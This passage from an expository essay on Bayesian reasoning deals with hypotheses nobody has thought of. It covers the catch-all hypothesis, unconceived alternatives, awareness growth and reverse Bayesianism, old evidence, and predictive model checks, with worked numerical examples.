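If some of the omitted theories are unknown, the second condition requires certainty that none of them would have made the observation probable. Fitelson and Thomason suspect that many episodes in the history of science meet neither condition. The first condition cannot be met when every stated hypothesis made the observation nearly impossible.

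Dorling's calculation about the moon is less vulnerable to this criticism than it might seem. Newton's theory, combined with an unknown influence on the earth's rotation, gave the observed rate a probability of 5 per cent, and Dorling's hypotheses together gave it about 2 per cent. A neglected theory with a prior of one in a thousand would therefore have ended with a probability of about 5 per cent even if it had made that rate certain.

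The neglected theory may have seemed too silly to mention. In another of Fitelson and Thomason's examples, every photograph and measurement from space indicates that the earth has four corners. They give a tetrahedral earth a prior of one in ten million. The evidence lowers the probability that the earth is a sphere to about one in a thousand, but someone who had left out the tetrahedron would still be 99.999 per cent sure of the sphere. In practice, one would also consider a hoax. Fitelson and Thomason think many scientists would realize they had to take the strange theory seriously, and they mainly criticize philosophers who use Bayes' rule to reconstruct the history of science.

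### A number or a reason to search?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky takes a more practical view through a character in a work of fiction. A person can consider only a few of the infinitely many possible hypotheses, so the rest may deserve nearly all the probability, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide what to do. The character observes that people usually rely on the relative odds of the models they have, without assigning a probability to the catch-all. They search harder for new hypotheses when things are going worse, and they can also check whether all their hypotheses are predicting less well than they should.

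One reader replied that people who do this are using a probability without stating it. If they expect their hypotheses to predict badly when none of them is true, they already have some idea of what the catch-all hypothesis predicts, and how hard they search depends on how probable they think the catch-all is.

Suppose a search for a new hypothesis about the die would cost a gambler $50. If the right hypothesis is missing, the search has a one in five chance of finding it, and finding it would be worth $5,000. The search is worth its cost if the probability q that the right hypothesis is missing satisfies:

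q × 1/5 × $5,000 > $50

This holds when q is above 5 per cent. A gambler who starts looking after the eighth six in a row, but not after the seventh, is acting as if the eighth raised q above 5 per cent.

The reader's reply seems right about anyone whose decisions are this consistent. But the number inferred from the gambler's behaviour only describes the gambler's opinion. It gives no reason to think eight sixes was the right point to start, so the likelihood is still missing.

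A reasoner can start searching for new explanations too late or too early. Mayo warns that a catch-all with a low prior, as Savage recommended, may take a long time to become probable enough to prompt a search. If its prior is one in a million and each observation doubles its odds, it passes 5 per cent only after 16 observations.

Shimony worried about the opposite mistake of letting the possibility of some unspecified bias undermine every test, because investigators who do this will never learn anything. When one of two investigators suspects that the sampling was biased, he recommends investigating further to check. He thinks serious investigators' judgements tend to be reliable once they have looked for such faults and found none, because similar judgements have usually proved right.

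### What the history of science suggests

In a 2006 book, the philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason to expect that scientists haven't thought of the right theory. Scientists often accept a theory because they have rejected every other one they can think of. This works only if the right theory was among those they considered. Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories equally well. He infers that today's theories probably have such *unconceived alternatives* too.

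*What you don't know can't hurt you* (Chakravartty, 2007) describes Stanford's argument as a combination of two older ones. One is that the available evidence may fit several theories, and the other is that many theories people once accepted proved false. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) reports Juha Saatsi's objection that Stanford's argument is therefore not very new. Even if Saatsi is right, the argument may be a good reason to give the catch-all a substantial prior.

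How much probability to keep depends on which past cases one counts. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) notes that Stanford's induction covers all domains and periods of science. Suppose a historian found that 15 of 20 fundamental theories in physics had been replaced by theories nobody had thought of when scientists accepted the originals. That would suggest a prior of about 75 per cent for the catch-all in fundamental physics. If the historian also counted modest claims, such as that the heart pumps blood, the figure would be much lower. Stanford accepts that people usually reason well by elimination in everyday life, where they can list the possibilities, so his argument gives a mechanic little reason to expect that a car has broken down in a way nobody has thought of.

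*The No Alternatives Argument* (Richard Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) considers the reverse inference, that if scientists have searched long and hard for an alternative to a theory and found none, there may be few to find. Physicists argued this way about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass, long before an experiment detected the Higgs particle in 2012.

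The argument assumes that the more alternatives there are, the less likely scientists are to fail to find one, and the less likely their current theory is to be adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. It also assumes that the number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is, and that if we knew this number, the failure to find an alternative would be no further evidence about the theory. Dawid and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions and some mild technical conditions, the failed search raises the probability that the theory is adequate. The proof holds even if the reasoner thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as the reasoner isn't certain of it.

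Failing to find alternatives to a theory can raise its probability only slightly, because the problem may be too hard for the people working on it. Suppose it is equally likely that there are no alternatives or ten, and that the theory has a 90 per cent chance of being adequate in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. If there are ten, scientists have a 10 per cent chance of finding none when the problem is easy and a 90 per cent chance when it is hard. If easy and hard problems are equally likely, a failed search raises both the probability that the theory is adequate and the probability that the problem is hard from 50 to 63 per cent. If the reasoner was already 90 per cent sure that the problem was hard, the probability that the theory is adequate rises only to 54 per cent.

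Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating the number of alternatives from the record of similar theories. If a research programme has repeatedly made successful predictions, there were probably few alternatives that scientists could have chosen by mistake. Dawid and colleagues admit that this part of their argument is informal. Their approach uses the same history as Stanford's but counts successful predictions instead of overlooked theories, so the two could give very different priors for the same theory.

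Scientists' failure to find alternative theories before a surprising observation may also be weak evidence that no alternative explains it. They were looking for theories that fitted the evidence they had. If the new observation was nearly impossible under the existing theory, they may have rejected the kind of theory that would explain it, or never looked for it.

### Counting causes nobody has seen

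Statisticians have a method for estimating the probability of something new when there are many similar cases to count. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the central idea to Alan Turing. If a naturalist has caught N butterflies and exactly n1 species appear only once in the collection, the probability that the next butterfly belongs to an unseen species is about:

n1 / N

To see why, suppose the naturalist removes one butterfly at random. Its species will be missing from the rest only if it was the sole example, which has probability n1/N. The next catch should be a new species about as often, if the naturalist samples in the same way from the same population.

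Suppose an engineer has traced the causes of 200 strange instrument readings. Loose connections caused 110 of them, software faults 60 and overheating 24, and each of the remaining six had a cause that occurred only once. The estimated probability that the next strange reading will have a cause not yet in the record is 6/200, or 3 per cent. This figure comes from data, unlike Savage's or Shimony's prior.

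The estimate depends on how the engineer groups the causes. If loose connections in different parts of the instrument count as different causes, and 40 of those parts failed only once, then 46 causes have a single example and the estimate rises to 23 per cent. If the engineer had seen every cause at least twice, the formula would give zero, which Cromwell's rule forbids. If the engineer blames a loose connection for a fault that had a new cause, the record makes new causes look rarer than they are.

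A cause can also be absent from the record even though someone has thought of it. The engineer may have thought of a lightning strike although none has happened yet, so the 3 per cent may include some hypotheses that could have had their own priors. The analogy is weaker still for fundamental theories, because there have been few of them, they didn't arise as independent draws from a stable population, and nobody can check which of the current ones are true.

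Even a good estimate of this kind only gives the catch-all a prior. The engineer could try to estimate its likelihood from the readings in the same record when each of the nine causes first appeared. If none of those readings was anything like the latest one, the engineer can conclude that new causes don't produce such readings very often. But with only nine cases, the engineer can't distinguish a likelihood of 10^-4 from one of 10^-12.

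## How should probabilities change when a new hypothesis is thought of?

A reasoner who thinks of a hypothesis for the first time has to give it a probability and decide what happens to the probabilities of the others. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that the testing strips work perfectly, and that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. It then occurs to her that the strips might be contaminated, which would make every test positive whether or not the food was infected.

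Five positive tests had a probability of 10^-10 if the kitchen was careful and 3.2 × 10^-4 if it was careless. If she began with even odds, then by Bayes' rule she is now more than 99.9999 per cent sure that the kitchen is careless. The result would have been certain under her new hypothesis, but that hypothesis has no prior for Bayes' rule to update.

### Why conditioning is not enough

Updating by Bayes' rule, also known as *conditioning*, only redistributes probability among the hypotheses a reasoner already has. In *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) explains that the probabilities of those hypotheses already sum to one, so a new hypothesis would have to start at zero and stay there.

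Philosophers and economists use the term *awareness growth* for coming to consider a hypothesis that was not in the hypothesis space before. Never having thought of a hypothesis is different from giving it probability zero. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, notes that a person who gives an event probability zero would bet everything they own against it. A person who is unaware of the event has no opinion about its negation either. Before the tests, the inspector had not considered whether the strips were clean, so she was not certain of it in the sense that would make her bet her house on it.

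The philosopher Clark Glymour, who raised the problem of new theories in 1980, anticipated the reply that an ideal Bayesian has already considered every possible theory and so "would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory". According to Aronowitz's *The Problem of New Theories*, Glymour thought this reply conflicted with the aim of using Bayesian theory to explain scientific argument, even at its best.

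### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn add a second rule for such cases and call the result open-minded Bayesianism. They treat a hypothesis as a set of probability assignments to the possible data. The hypothesis that the kitchen is careless contains a single assignment, in which each dish has a 20 per cent chance of testing positive. The catch-all contains every assignment the stated hypotheses leave out, including some that make five positives certain and some that make them impossible.

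They don't put a number on the catch-all's prior or its likelihood, but write them as unknowns, τ and x(E), where E is the evidence. The inspector then proceeds as follows:

1. Before the tests, she multiplies the prior of each stated hypothesis by 1 − τ to leave room for the catch-all. The careful and careless kitchens each get (1 − τ)/2.
2. After the tests, she conditions on E as usual. She can't calculate any posterior, because P(E) now includes the unknown term τ × x(E). But this term cancels when she compares two stated hypotheses, so she still knows that a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one.
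3. When she thinks of contaminated strips, she divides τ into a prior for the new hypothesis and a smaller prior for what remains of the catch-all. She assigns both retroactively, as if she had done so before the tests.
4. She works out how probable the new hypothesis made E and conditions on E again with the longer list.

The ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same, because neither their relative priors nor their likelihoods have changed. If probabilities are normalized over the stated hypotheses alone and the new hypothesis ends up with probability q, the second rule multiplies every old posterior by 1 − q.

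Suppose the inspector decides that contaminated strips should have had a prior of 1 per cent, and divides the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen. The table shows her probabilities, assuming that one of the stated hypotheses is true.

| Hypothesis | Posterior before the new idea | Revised prior | Likelihood | Revised posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 3.1 × 10^-7 | 49.5% | 10^-10 | 4.9 × 10^-9 |
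| Careless kitchen | almost 1 | 49.5% | 3.2 × 10^-4 | 1.6% |
| Contaminated strips | none | 1% | 1 | 98.4% |

A careless kitchen is still 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one, but adding the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated has reduced the probability of each by over 98 per cent. The 98.4 per cent probability of contamination holds only if she sets aside the catch-all, which still includes the hypothesis that the cook put infected eggs in all five dishes. That would also have made every test positive.

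Earman worried that if new theories draw their initial probabilities from the catch-all, each will leave less for later ones, until a new theory hardly stands a chance. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that this can't happen if nobody has assigned the catch-all a probability. They accept that the inspector then learns what to believe only on the supposition that the truth is on her current list. Their position is much the same as Lindley's and Salmon's, but adds a rule for moving from one list to the next.

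### Reverse Bayesianism

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, arrived at a similar rule from a theory of choice. They assume that a person's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which actions the person happens to know about. If P is the person's probability before awareness grows and P+ is the probability afterwards, then for any two old possibilities A and B that had positive probability:

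P+(A) / P+(B) = P(A) / P(B)

When a new hypothesis adds possibilities, reverse Bayesianism keeps the probability ratios among the old ones unchanged, just as conditioning does among the possibilities that remain after others are removed.

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) illustrates it with a weather forecast borrowed from Richard Bradley. You give a probability of 0.4 to tomorrow being cold and rainy and 0.1 to its being cold and snowy. Then you realise that it might be misty instead, which is an *expansion* of the possibilities. If mist gets a probability of 0.2, the other two fall to 0.32 and 0.08, and rain is still four times as probable as snow. Realising that the air might be humid or dry would be a *refinement*. You would divide the 0.4 between humid and dry versions of a cold, rainy day, and the total would stay at 0.4.

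The rule doesn't determine how probable mist is or how to divide the 0.4. It is appealing because it changes as little as possible. Thinking of mist gives you no obvious reason to change your mind about whether rain is more likely than snow.

### When the old ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that thinking of a new possibility sometimes does give you a reason to change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one example, your partner claims to be working late, but you see her go into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, a possibility you hadn't considered. An affair now seems less likely relative to their just being good friends.

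To see why, suppose that before that evening you gave an affair a probability of 2 per cent and friendship 98 per cent. You thought the probability of a secret visit on a given evening was 10 per cent if they were having an affair and 0.1 per cent if they were friends. Once you learn of the visit, an affair is about twice as probable as friendship. But you chose the 0.1 per cent figure without considering parties. If allowing for them raises it to 1.1 per cent, friendship becomes more than five times as probable as an affair.

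Here the rule fails for the posteriors but could still hold for the priors. The odds before that evening remain 2:98, but the likelihood of the visit under one of the old hypotheses changes. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the problem because each of their stated hypotheses has a fixed likelihood. "They are friends" is vaguer, as everyday hypotheses usually are.

Another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples is a refinement. You think a cinema is showing a foreign-language film that is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that the language might be easy or difficult. You expect easy language because the owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers. If you are 90 per cent sure that the language is easy, and thrillers make up 70 per cent of the easy films and 30 per cent of the difficult ones, the probability of a thriller rises from 50 to 66 per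 cent.

A defender might say that you already knew about the owner and should have expected a thriller all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you could not have inferred this before you thought about language. The defender could try to rescue the rule as with the party, by going back to what you would have thought before you knew anything about the owner. But hardly anyone could say what that was, and the rule becomes less useful the further back one has to go to find ratios that stay fixed.

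Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker principle, that your probabilities should stay the same *conditional on* the old possibilities being the only ones. For refinements, the principle amounts to reverse Bayesianism, so the cinema example is a counterexample to it too. They leave open whether it holds for expansions.

### Another tenant, another coin

Mahtani gives counterexamples in which the meaning of the evidence doesn't change. In one, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to the singer being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also give probability 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

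If every old ratio stays the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the other tenant gets probability zero. The sensible response is to keep the landlord and Bob equal, perhaps at 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises to 0.6.

Now suppose that someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and a lion a probability of 0.5 each. You then learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads should stay at 0.5, because the design on a fair coin has no effect on how it lands, and Stonehenge's probability should come only from the lion's. If you instead copied your reasoning about the flat, you would lower heads and the lion to 0.4 each and give Stonehenge 0.2, which would make tails more probable than heads.

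The two cases start with the same probabilities, so no rule based only on those probabilities can give the right answer in both. Steele and Stefánsson had proposed applying reverse Bayesianism only to pairs of possibilities that the new one doesn't discriminate between. Mahtani shows that this restriction allows the right answer about the flat but requires heads and the lion to stay equally probable, which is wrong for the coin.

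Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Meeting another tenant at Bob's home would hardly surprise you if you were visiting for the first time and it looked like shared housing, but it would astonish you if you had stayed in his cosy flat many times. This difference must come from an attitude you already had, and Mahtani thinks that attitude also determines how your probabilities should change.

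The examples also suggest that, before using Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule, a reasoner should check whether the new hypothesis competes with all the old ones or is a version of one of them. The hypothesis that the inspector's strips were contaminated competes with both hypotheses about the kitchen. The Stonehenge hypothesis is a version of tails, so its probability should be taken from the probability of tails, not from a separate catch-all hypothesis.

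### Defences and repairs

To repair reverse Bayesianism, *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) generalises it by splitting the change into two steps. Becoming aware of the new hypothesis leaves the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged, but an ordinary conditioning step may then change them. Steele and Stefánsson object to descriptions of this kind because in their examples the person learns nothing else that would count as a second step. Their objection is stronger for the cinema example than for the party example, where a friend's suggestion might itself be evidence.

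Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently, with a person first revising the set of possibilities and then extending their beliefs to it. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. This fits the flat and coin cases well, because the difficulty in both is deciding where the new possibility belongs. Romanovskiy accepts that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but would keep it as part of a general procedure for revising probabilities, rather than conclude that there is no systematic way to proceed.

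Others think Bayesians don't need a second rule. Maher (1995), in *Probabilities for new theories*, maintains that Bayesian theory already deals successfully with theories nobody has thought of before, and that it allows the probabilities of existing theories to change as a result. As Steele and Stefánsson describe his method, the reasoner's hypothesis space contains a placeholder with positive probability for each theory yet to be formulated. For example, a gambler might give the next explanation anyone suggests for a strange run of sixes a one in ten chance of being right. On hearing the suggestion, the gambler learns what the placeholder stood for and can condition on that.

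Because this is ordinary learning, the old ratios can change, so the party and cinema examples pose no special difficulty. Steele and Stefánsson object that placeholders limit in advance what the reasoner can later become aware of. They also doubt that it helps to describe someone as having beliefs about propositions whose content that person cannot specify. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism against the charge that catch-all propositions are defective. De Canson holds that becoming aware of something always refines possibilities the reasoner already had, by making the reasoner better at telling them apart.

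Schipper's 2025 paper generalises reverse Bayesianism to people who aren't fully confident in their priors. He adapts a procedure by the economist Pietro Ortoleva, in which a person chooses the prior they trust most and reconsiders if something happens that the prior made too improbable. In Schipper's version, a new idea alone can prompt them to reconsider.

Suppose you have 90 per cent confidence in a prior that gives an event a probability of 1/2, and 10 per cent in a prior that gives it 2/3. You then become aware of a second event. Each prior can be extended in many ways to cover the four combinations of the two events happening or not. If you spread your confidence in the first prior evenly over ten extensions, each gets 9 per cent. If you consider only one extension of the second prior, it keeps the full 10 per cent and becomes your favourite. If you then act on your favourite, an observer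 will see your odds on the first event jump from 1:1 to 2:1, even though every extension preserved the odds given by its original prior.

This result depends on acting on one favourite prior. Someone who averaged the two priors would give the first event a probability of about 52 per cent both before and after. So the example mainly shows the risk of choosing a single model when one's confidence is spread over several, and is a weaker reason to abandon old ratios.

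Schipper nevertheless expects reverse Bayesianism's most productive period to be still to come, because it lets economists work out how contracts should change when people become aware of more possibilities. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) applies it to an employer-like "principal" who offers a menu of contracts to an agent whose costs are unknown. The agent may raise a new possibility for strategic reasons, so the principal should consider what the agent gains by mentioning it. The paper therefore requires the old probability ratios to hold only for the types of agent that the principal still cannot rule out. The rule's usefulness in such models gives economists a reason to assume it, but does not answer Mahtani.

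In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), agents revise their beliefs about what causes what when an observation surprises them. In the basic model, an agent who has had to abandon her beliefs several times is still certain that the truth is among her current ones. The paper then adds an agent who knows that she is unaware of some models but doesn't know which ones. If she did, she could move a little probability to them.

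There may be no single correct rule. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* applies the standard arguments for conditioning on new evidence to awareness growth, such as thinking of a new hypothesis. The arguments all support the same rule for new evidence, but they support conflicting rules for awareness growth.

### Evidence that was already known

New hypotheses are often inspired by an observation that the old ones could not explain. Astronomers had known about Mercury's anomaly for over fifty years when general relativity explained it, and physicists regarded this success as strong support for the theory. But someone who is certain of an observation E gives it probability 1, and so gives it probability 1 under every hypothesis H that isn't already ruled out. Bayes' rule then yields:

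P(H | E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H)

The observation seems to add nothing, which is the *problem of old evidence*. Glymour raised it together with the problem of new theories. Aronowitz traces both to Glymour's view that a theory is an explanation and not just a list of the probabilities it gives to observations. A Bayesian would treat a complete table of relativity's consequences as equivalent to the theory, but a scientist would not.

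Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that the new theory gets its support from the discovery that it implies or explains the old evidence. Physicists already knew how Mercury moved, but they didn't know that Einstein's equations implied it until someone did the calculation. To represent such a discovery, a Bayesian has to give up the usual assumption that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of a theory at once.

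Suppose a physicist in 1915 gave general relativity a probability of 20 per cent before seeing its calculation of the advance of Mercury's perihelion. The physicist thought the calculation had an 80 per cent chance of matching the observed advance if the theory was true, and a 2 per cent chance if the theory was false. Learning that the calculation matched multiplies the odds by 40, from 1:4 to 10:1, and raises the theory's probability to 91 per cent.

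Garber's proposal also explains why Hall's altered law of gravity received so little credit for fitting the same data. Hall chose the exponent to fit the advance, so his law was sure to predict it whether or not the law was true. Learning that it did therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The proposal works less well for a student who learns about general relativity and its success with Mercury in the same lecture. The student never assigned the theory a probability while unaware of that success, yet Mercury's orbit is surely evidence for the student too. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic to Garber's approach but point out that it assumes the theory is already in the hypothesis space. Garber's approach would not have helped the inspector, who saw immediately that contaminated strips explained her results and only needed to know how to add that hypothesis.

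### Counting the evidence twice

Open-minded Bayesianism lets old evidence support a new hypothesis by giving the hypothesis the prior it would have had before the evidence arrived. After seeing five positives, the inspector has to estimate how probable she would have thought contamination before the tests.

Suppose the manufacturer's records show that one batch of strips in 10,000 is contaminated. If she uses that as her prior and divides the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen, the posterior probability of contamination is 38 per cent. If she instead asks herself how plausible contamination seems, the five positives will already have influenced her answer. She might say 38 per cent, which would be correct as a posterior. But if she then uses it as a prior and conditions on the five positives, she will get over 99.9 per cent, because she has used the same evidence twice.

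She could also make the opposite mistake by setting contamination's current probability to one in 10,000 and scaling down the other hypotheses' probabilities to fit. The old evidence would then play no part. Wenmackers and Romeijn see this danger in a version of their method that leaves out the catch-all and lets the reasoner assign a new hypothesis a posterior directly. They recommend that version for ordinary updating, but want the reasoner to go back and set a proper prior whenever a new hypothesis appears.

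They suggest basing this prior on base rates or other objective information, such as the manufacturer's records. No such records exist for a new theory of gravitation. Aronowitz argues that how to accommodate a new theory should depend partly on where it came from. If the inspector thought of contamination because she remembered a recall notice, she had a reason for the idea besides the five positives. But if she went through hundreds of far-fetched stories until one fitted, the fit is very weak evidence for that story, and her retroactive prior for it should be correspondingly small.

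New evidence can make the exact prior less important. The inspector could dip an unused strip from the same batch in clean water. If the only possibilities are that the whole batch is contaminated or that the strips work perfectly, the result will show which is true, whether her prior for contamination was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

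## How can a model be found wanting when no rival is on the table?

Before the food inspector thought of contaminated strips, Bayes' rule had made her more than 99.9999 per cent sure that the kitchen was careless. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positive tests only about once in 3,000 visits. That figure might have made her suspicious of her whole list of hypotheses before she could think of another. Statisticians have several ways to test such a suspicion.

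### Estimation and criticism

George Box thought that scientists alternate between two kinds of inference. In *estimation*, they take a model for granted and work out what the data imply about its unknown quantities. In *criticism*, they ask whether the model could plausibly have produced such data. In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, Box (1982) says that Bayes' rule completely solves the problem of estimation, but that the most essential part of criticism needs non-Bayesian significance tests.

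The two tasks correspond to two factors of a Bayesian model. If M is the model, including its prior, θ is the unknown quantity and y is the data, then:

p(y, θ | M) = p(θ | y, M) × p(y | M)

The posterior, p(θ | y, M), serves for estimation. The predictive probability, p(y | M), serves for criticism, because a statistician can calculate it for every possible data set in advance and then see where the actual data fall. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, reduce this comparison to one number:

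Pr[ p(y | M) ≤ p(y_observed | M) | M ]

This *predictive check* is the probability, if the model is true, of getting data no more probable than the observed data. Like Weaver's index, it compares the observation's probability with those of the other possible outcomes, so a tiny p(y) does not count against the model if the other outcomes were just as improbable.

In Box's example, the prior for a success rate has a mean of 0.2 and carries as much weight as 20 trials. If the next ten trials bring three successes, the check gives 0.42, and there is no reason to question the model. If they bring eight, the check gives 0.0013. The posterior mean is then 0.4, which is twice the prior mean and half the observed rate of 0.8. This is a poor compromise, like the one in the earlier conflict between a belief and an instrument, and calculating the posterior does not reveal the problem.

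Suppose the statistician is so sure the rate is 0.2 that the prior gives every other value zero probability. The posterior will then stay at 0.2 whatever the data. The predictive check becomes an ordinary significance test, with a p-value of about 0.00008 for eight successes, so it can discredit a prior that Bayes' rule could never change.

Some statisticians prefer to criticise models by giving each candidate a prior and comparing their posterior probabilities. Box objects that a model with a posterior probability of 0.998 among three candidates may still do far worse than a fourth that nobody has considered. He thinks studying the favoured model's predictions would very likely expose the problem and might give clues to the fourth model.

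### Checking one assumption at a time

One number for a whole data set can't show which assumption is wrong, so Bailey and Box apply the same check to particular features of the data in a fixed order. They first check the pattern of the readings around their average, which tests assumptions such as independence and normal errors. They then test the prior for the variance, and finally the prior for the mean.

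They try this on an example from a 1970 textbook by Morris DeGroot. The prior puts the mean at 2, but with only the weight of a tenth of a reading, and puts the variance at about 1/3, with the weight of six degrees of freedom. Ten readings have a mean of 4.20 and a variance of 0.60. The check on the variance is a ratio:

F = 0.60 / (1/3) = 1.80

If the model is true, a ratio this large or larger has a probability of about one in four. The check on the mean divides the gap between 4.20 and 2 by the spread one should expect. It uses a variance of 0.493, which pools the prior's figure with the sample's:

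t = (4.20 − 2) / √[0.493 × (1/0.1 + 1/10)] = 0.986

A gap at least this large in either direction has a probability of about one in three, so neither part of the prior conflicts with the data. If the ten readings had averaged 12 with the same spread, t would have been about 4.5, and a value that large occurs about once in 2,000 times. The statistician would then have had reason to doubt the prior for the mean but not for the variance.

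Bailey and Box could not run their initial check on this example because DeGroot gives only the mean and the sum of squares for the ten readings. Nobody could tell from those two figures whether the readings had climbed steadily through the day.

Philip Dawid objected that predictive checks go wrong when the prior is very vague. A common prior for expressing ignorance about a success rate is a limiting case that puts all the predictive probability on no successes or all successes, so any mixed result discredits the model. Bailey and Box answer that the problem arises only in the limit. Just short of the limit, with both parameters of a beta prior set to 0.01, five successes in ten trials get a check value of about 0.002. That low value seems correct, since this prior, though meant to express ignorance, puts nearly all its probability on rates close to 0 or 1.

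### The score test

There is a simple version of the check for a hypothesis that fixes the probability of every outcome. Suppose a coin is supposed to land heads 90 per cent of the time. The hypothesis's score on a sequence is the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it gave to that exact sequence. Each head adds −0.152 bits and each tail −3.322. If the hypothesis is true, the score after 100 flips has:

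mean = 100 × [0.9 × (−0.152) + 0.1 × (−3.322)] = −46.9 bits

standard deviation = √100 × √(0.9 × 0.1) × log₂ 9 = 9.5 bits

A sequence with 60 heads scores −142 bits, which is ten standard deviations below the mean. The exact probability of 60 heads or fewer is about 3 × 10^-15. The normal approximation gives about 10^-23, which exaggerates how improbable the result is, the kind of error Jaynes warned about.

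Arbital's *Strictly confused* calls a hypothesis strictly confused when it predicts the data much worse than it should if it were true. In its example, the same 90 per cent coin produces 50 heads, and a reasoner can see that something is wrong without having thought of a fair coin.

This is Good's logarithmic measure of surprise with a standard deviation added. Like Good's measure, it cannot reveal that a fair-coin model is wrong, because no sequence can score worse than expected under that model.

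The test can also miss problems with the 90 per cent hypothesis. Ninety heads followed by ten tails score exactly the expected −46.9, because only the number of heads affects the score. A run of 100 heads scores −15.2, which is 3.3 standard deviations better than expected. Someone who looks only for bad scores would let that run pass, although its probability under the hypothesis was one in 38,000.

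### Posterior predictive checks

Box's check compares the data with what the model predicted before anyone saw them. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued for adding frequency calculations to the Bayesian's tool-kit, and Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, credit him with the formal definition of a check that uses the model *after* fitting. The statistician chooses a statistic T, such as the largest reading, and then proceeds as follows:

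1. Draw a value of θ from the posterior.
2. Use it to simulate a replicated data set, y_rep, of the same size as the real one.
3. Compare T(y_rep) with T(y).
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the replicated value is at least as large.

The resulting fraction estimates the posterior predictive p-value:

Pr[ T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y, M ]

A posterior predictive check would have helped Lindley's scientist, who modeled alternating digits as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. That model could not come to predict the alternation, however much data it was given. After 100 digits, strings simulated from the posterior switch between zero and one about 49 times, with a standard deviation of about 5, but the real string switches 99 times. The mismatch shows that the model is wrong and suggests trying one in which each digit depends on the one before.

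Gelman and colleagues describe a brain scanner that recorded about six million gamma rays, sorted into 22,464 groups. Their model predicted the count in each group from an image of the brain. Even for the best-fitting image, the measure of misfit was about 30,000, when random noise alone should have produced a value below about 23,000. They had no rival model to prefer, only a list of possible causes that included errors in the description of the scanner, noise larger than assumed, and the division of the image into small squares.

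Another of their examples gave a less clear-cut result. They modelled deaths among people aged 35 to 64 who held a certain insurance policy, assuming that the death rate rises faster and faster with age. Using a measure of misfit that depends on the unknown rates, they found a p-value of 6.3 per cent. A graph was more informative, showing that the misfit was worst at the oldest ages, where the observed rate fell from 19 deaths per thousand at 61 to 9 per thousand at 63. Gelman and colleagues recommend such graphs whenever feasible.

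### Using the data twice

A posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to judge the fit. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) shows how much this can conceal. Suppose the prior for a quantity is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and ten readings with a standard deviation of 1 average 25. That average is five standard deviations from the prior mean, and Box's check gives a p-value of about six in ten million. But the posterior mean is 24.9, so data simulated from the posterior look much like the real data. If the check measures the distance between the average reading and the true value, the paper's formula gives a posterior p-value of 0.48.

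They also cite a case in which the statisticians M. J. Bayarri and Jim Berger found a posterior p-value of 0.409 although the data clashed seriously with the model. The posterior check is stricter when there are too few data to pull the posterior all the way to them. For the instrument that read 10 when the prior was centred on 0, Box's check gives a p-value of 1.5 in a trillion, and the posterior check gives about one in 22,000.

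Middling values are therefore hard to interpret. In 1882 Simon Newcomb timed the passage of light 66 times and got two readings far below the rest. A check on the smallest reading shows that a normal distribution doesn't fit. In their textbook, Gelman and others also check whether the middle of the data is lopsided, get a value of 0.26 from 200 simulations, and conclude that chance easily explains any asymmetry. Hjort and colleagues get 0.208 from a million simulations, and object that nobody can say whether 0.208 is surprising without knowing which values a true model tends to produce.

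Their remedy is to simulate many data sets from the prior and the model, calculate the posterior p-value for each, and report how often it is as low as the one for the real data. In the example with the ten readings, this turns 0.48 back into six in ten million, although detecting so small a probability would take many millions of simulated data sets. The result again depends heavily on the prior, which they regard as an advantage.

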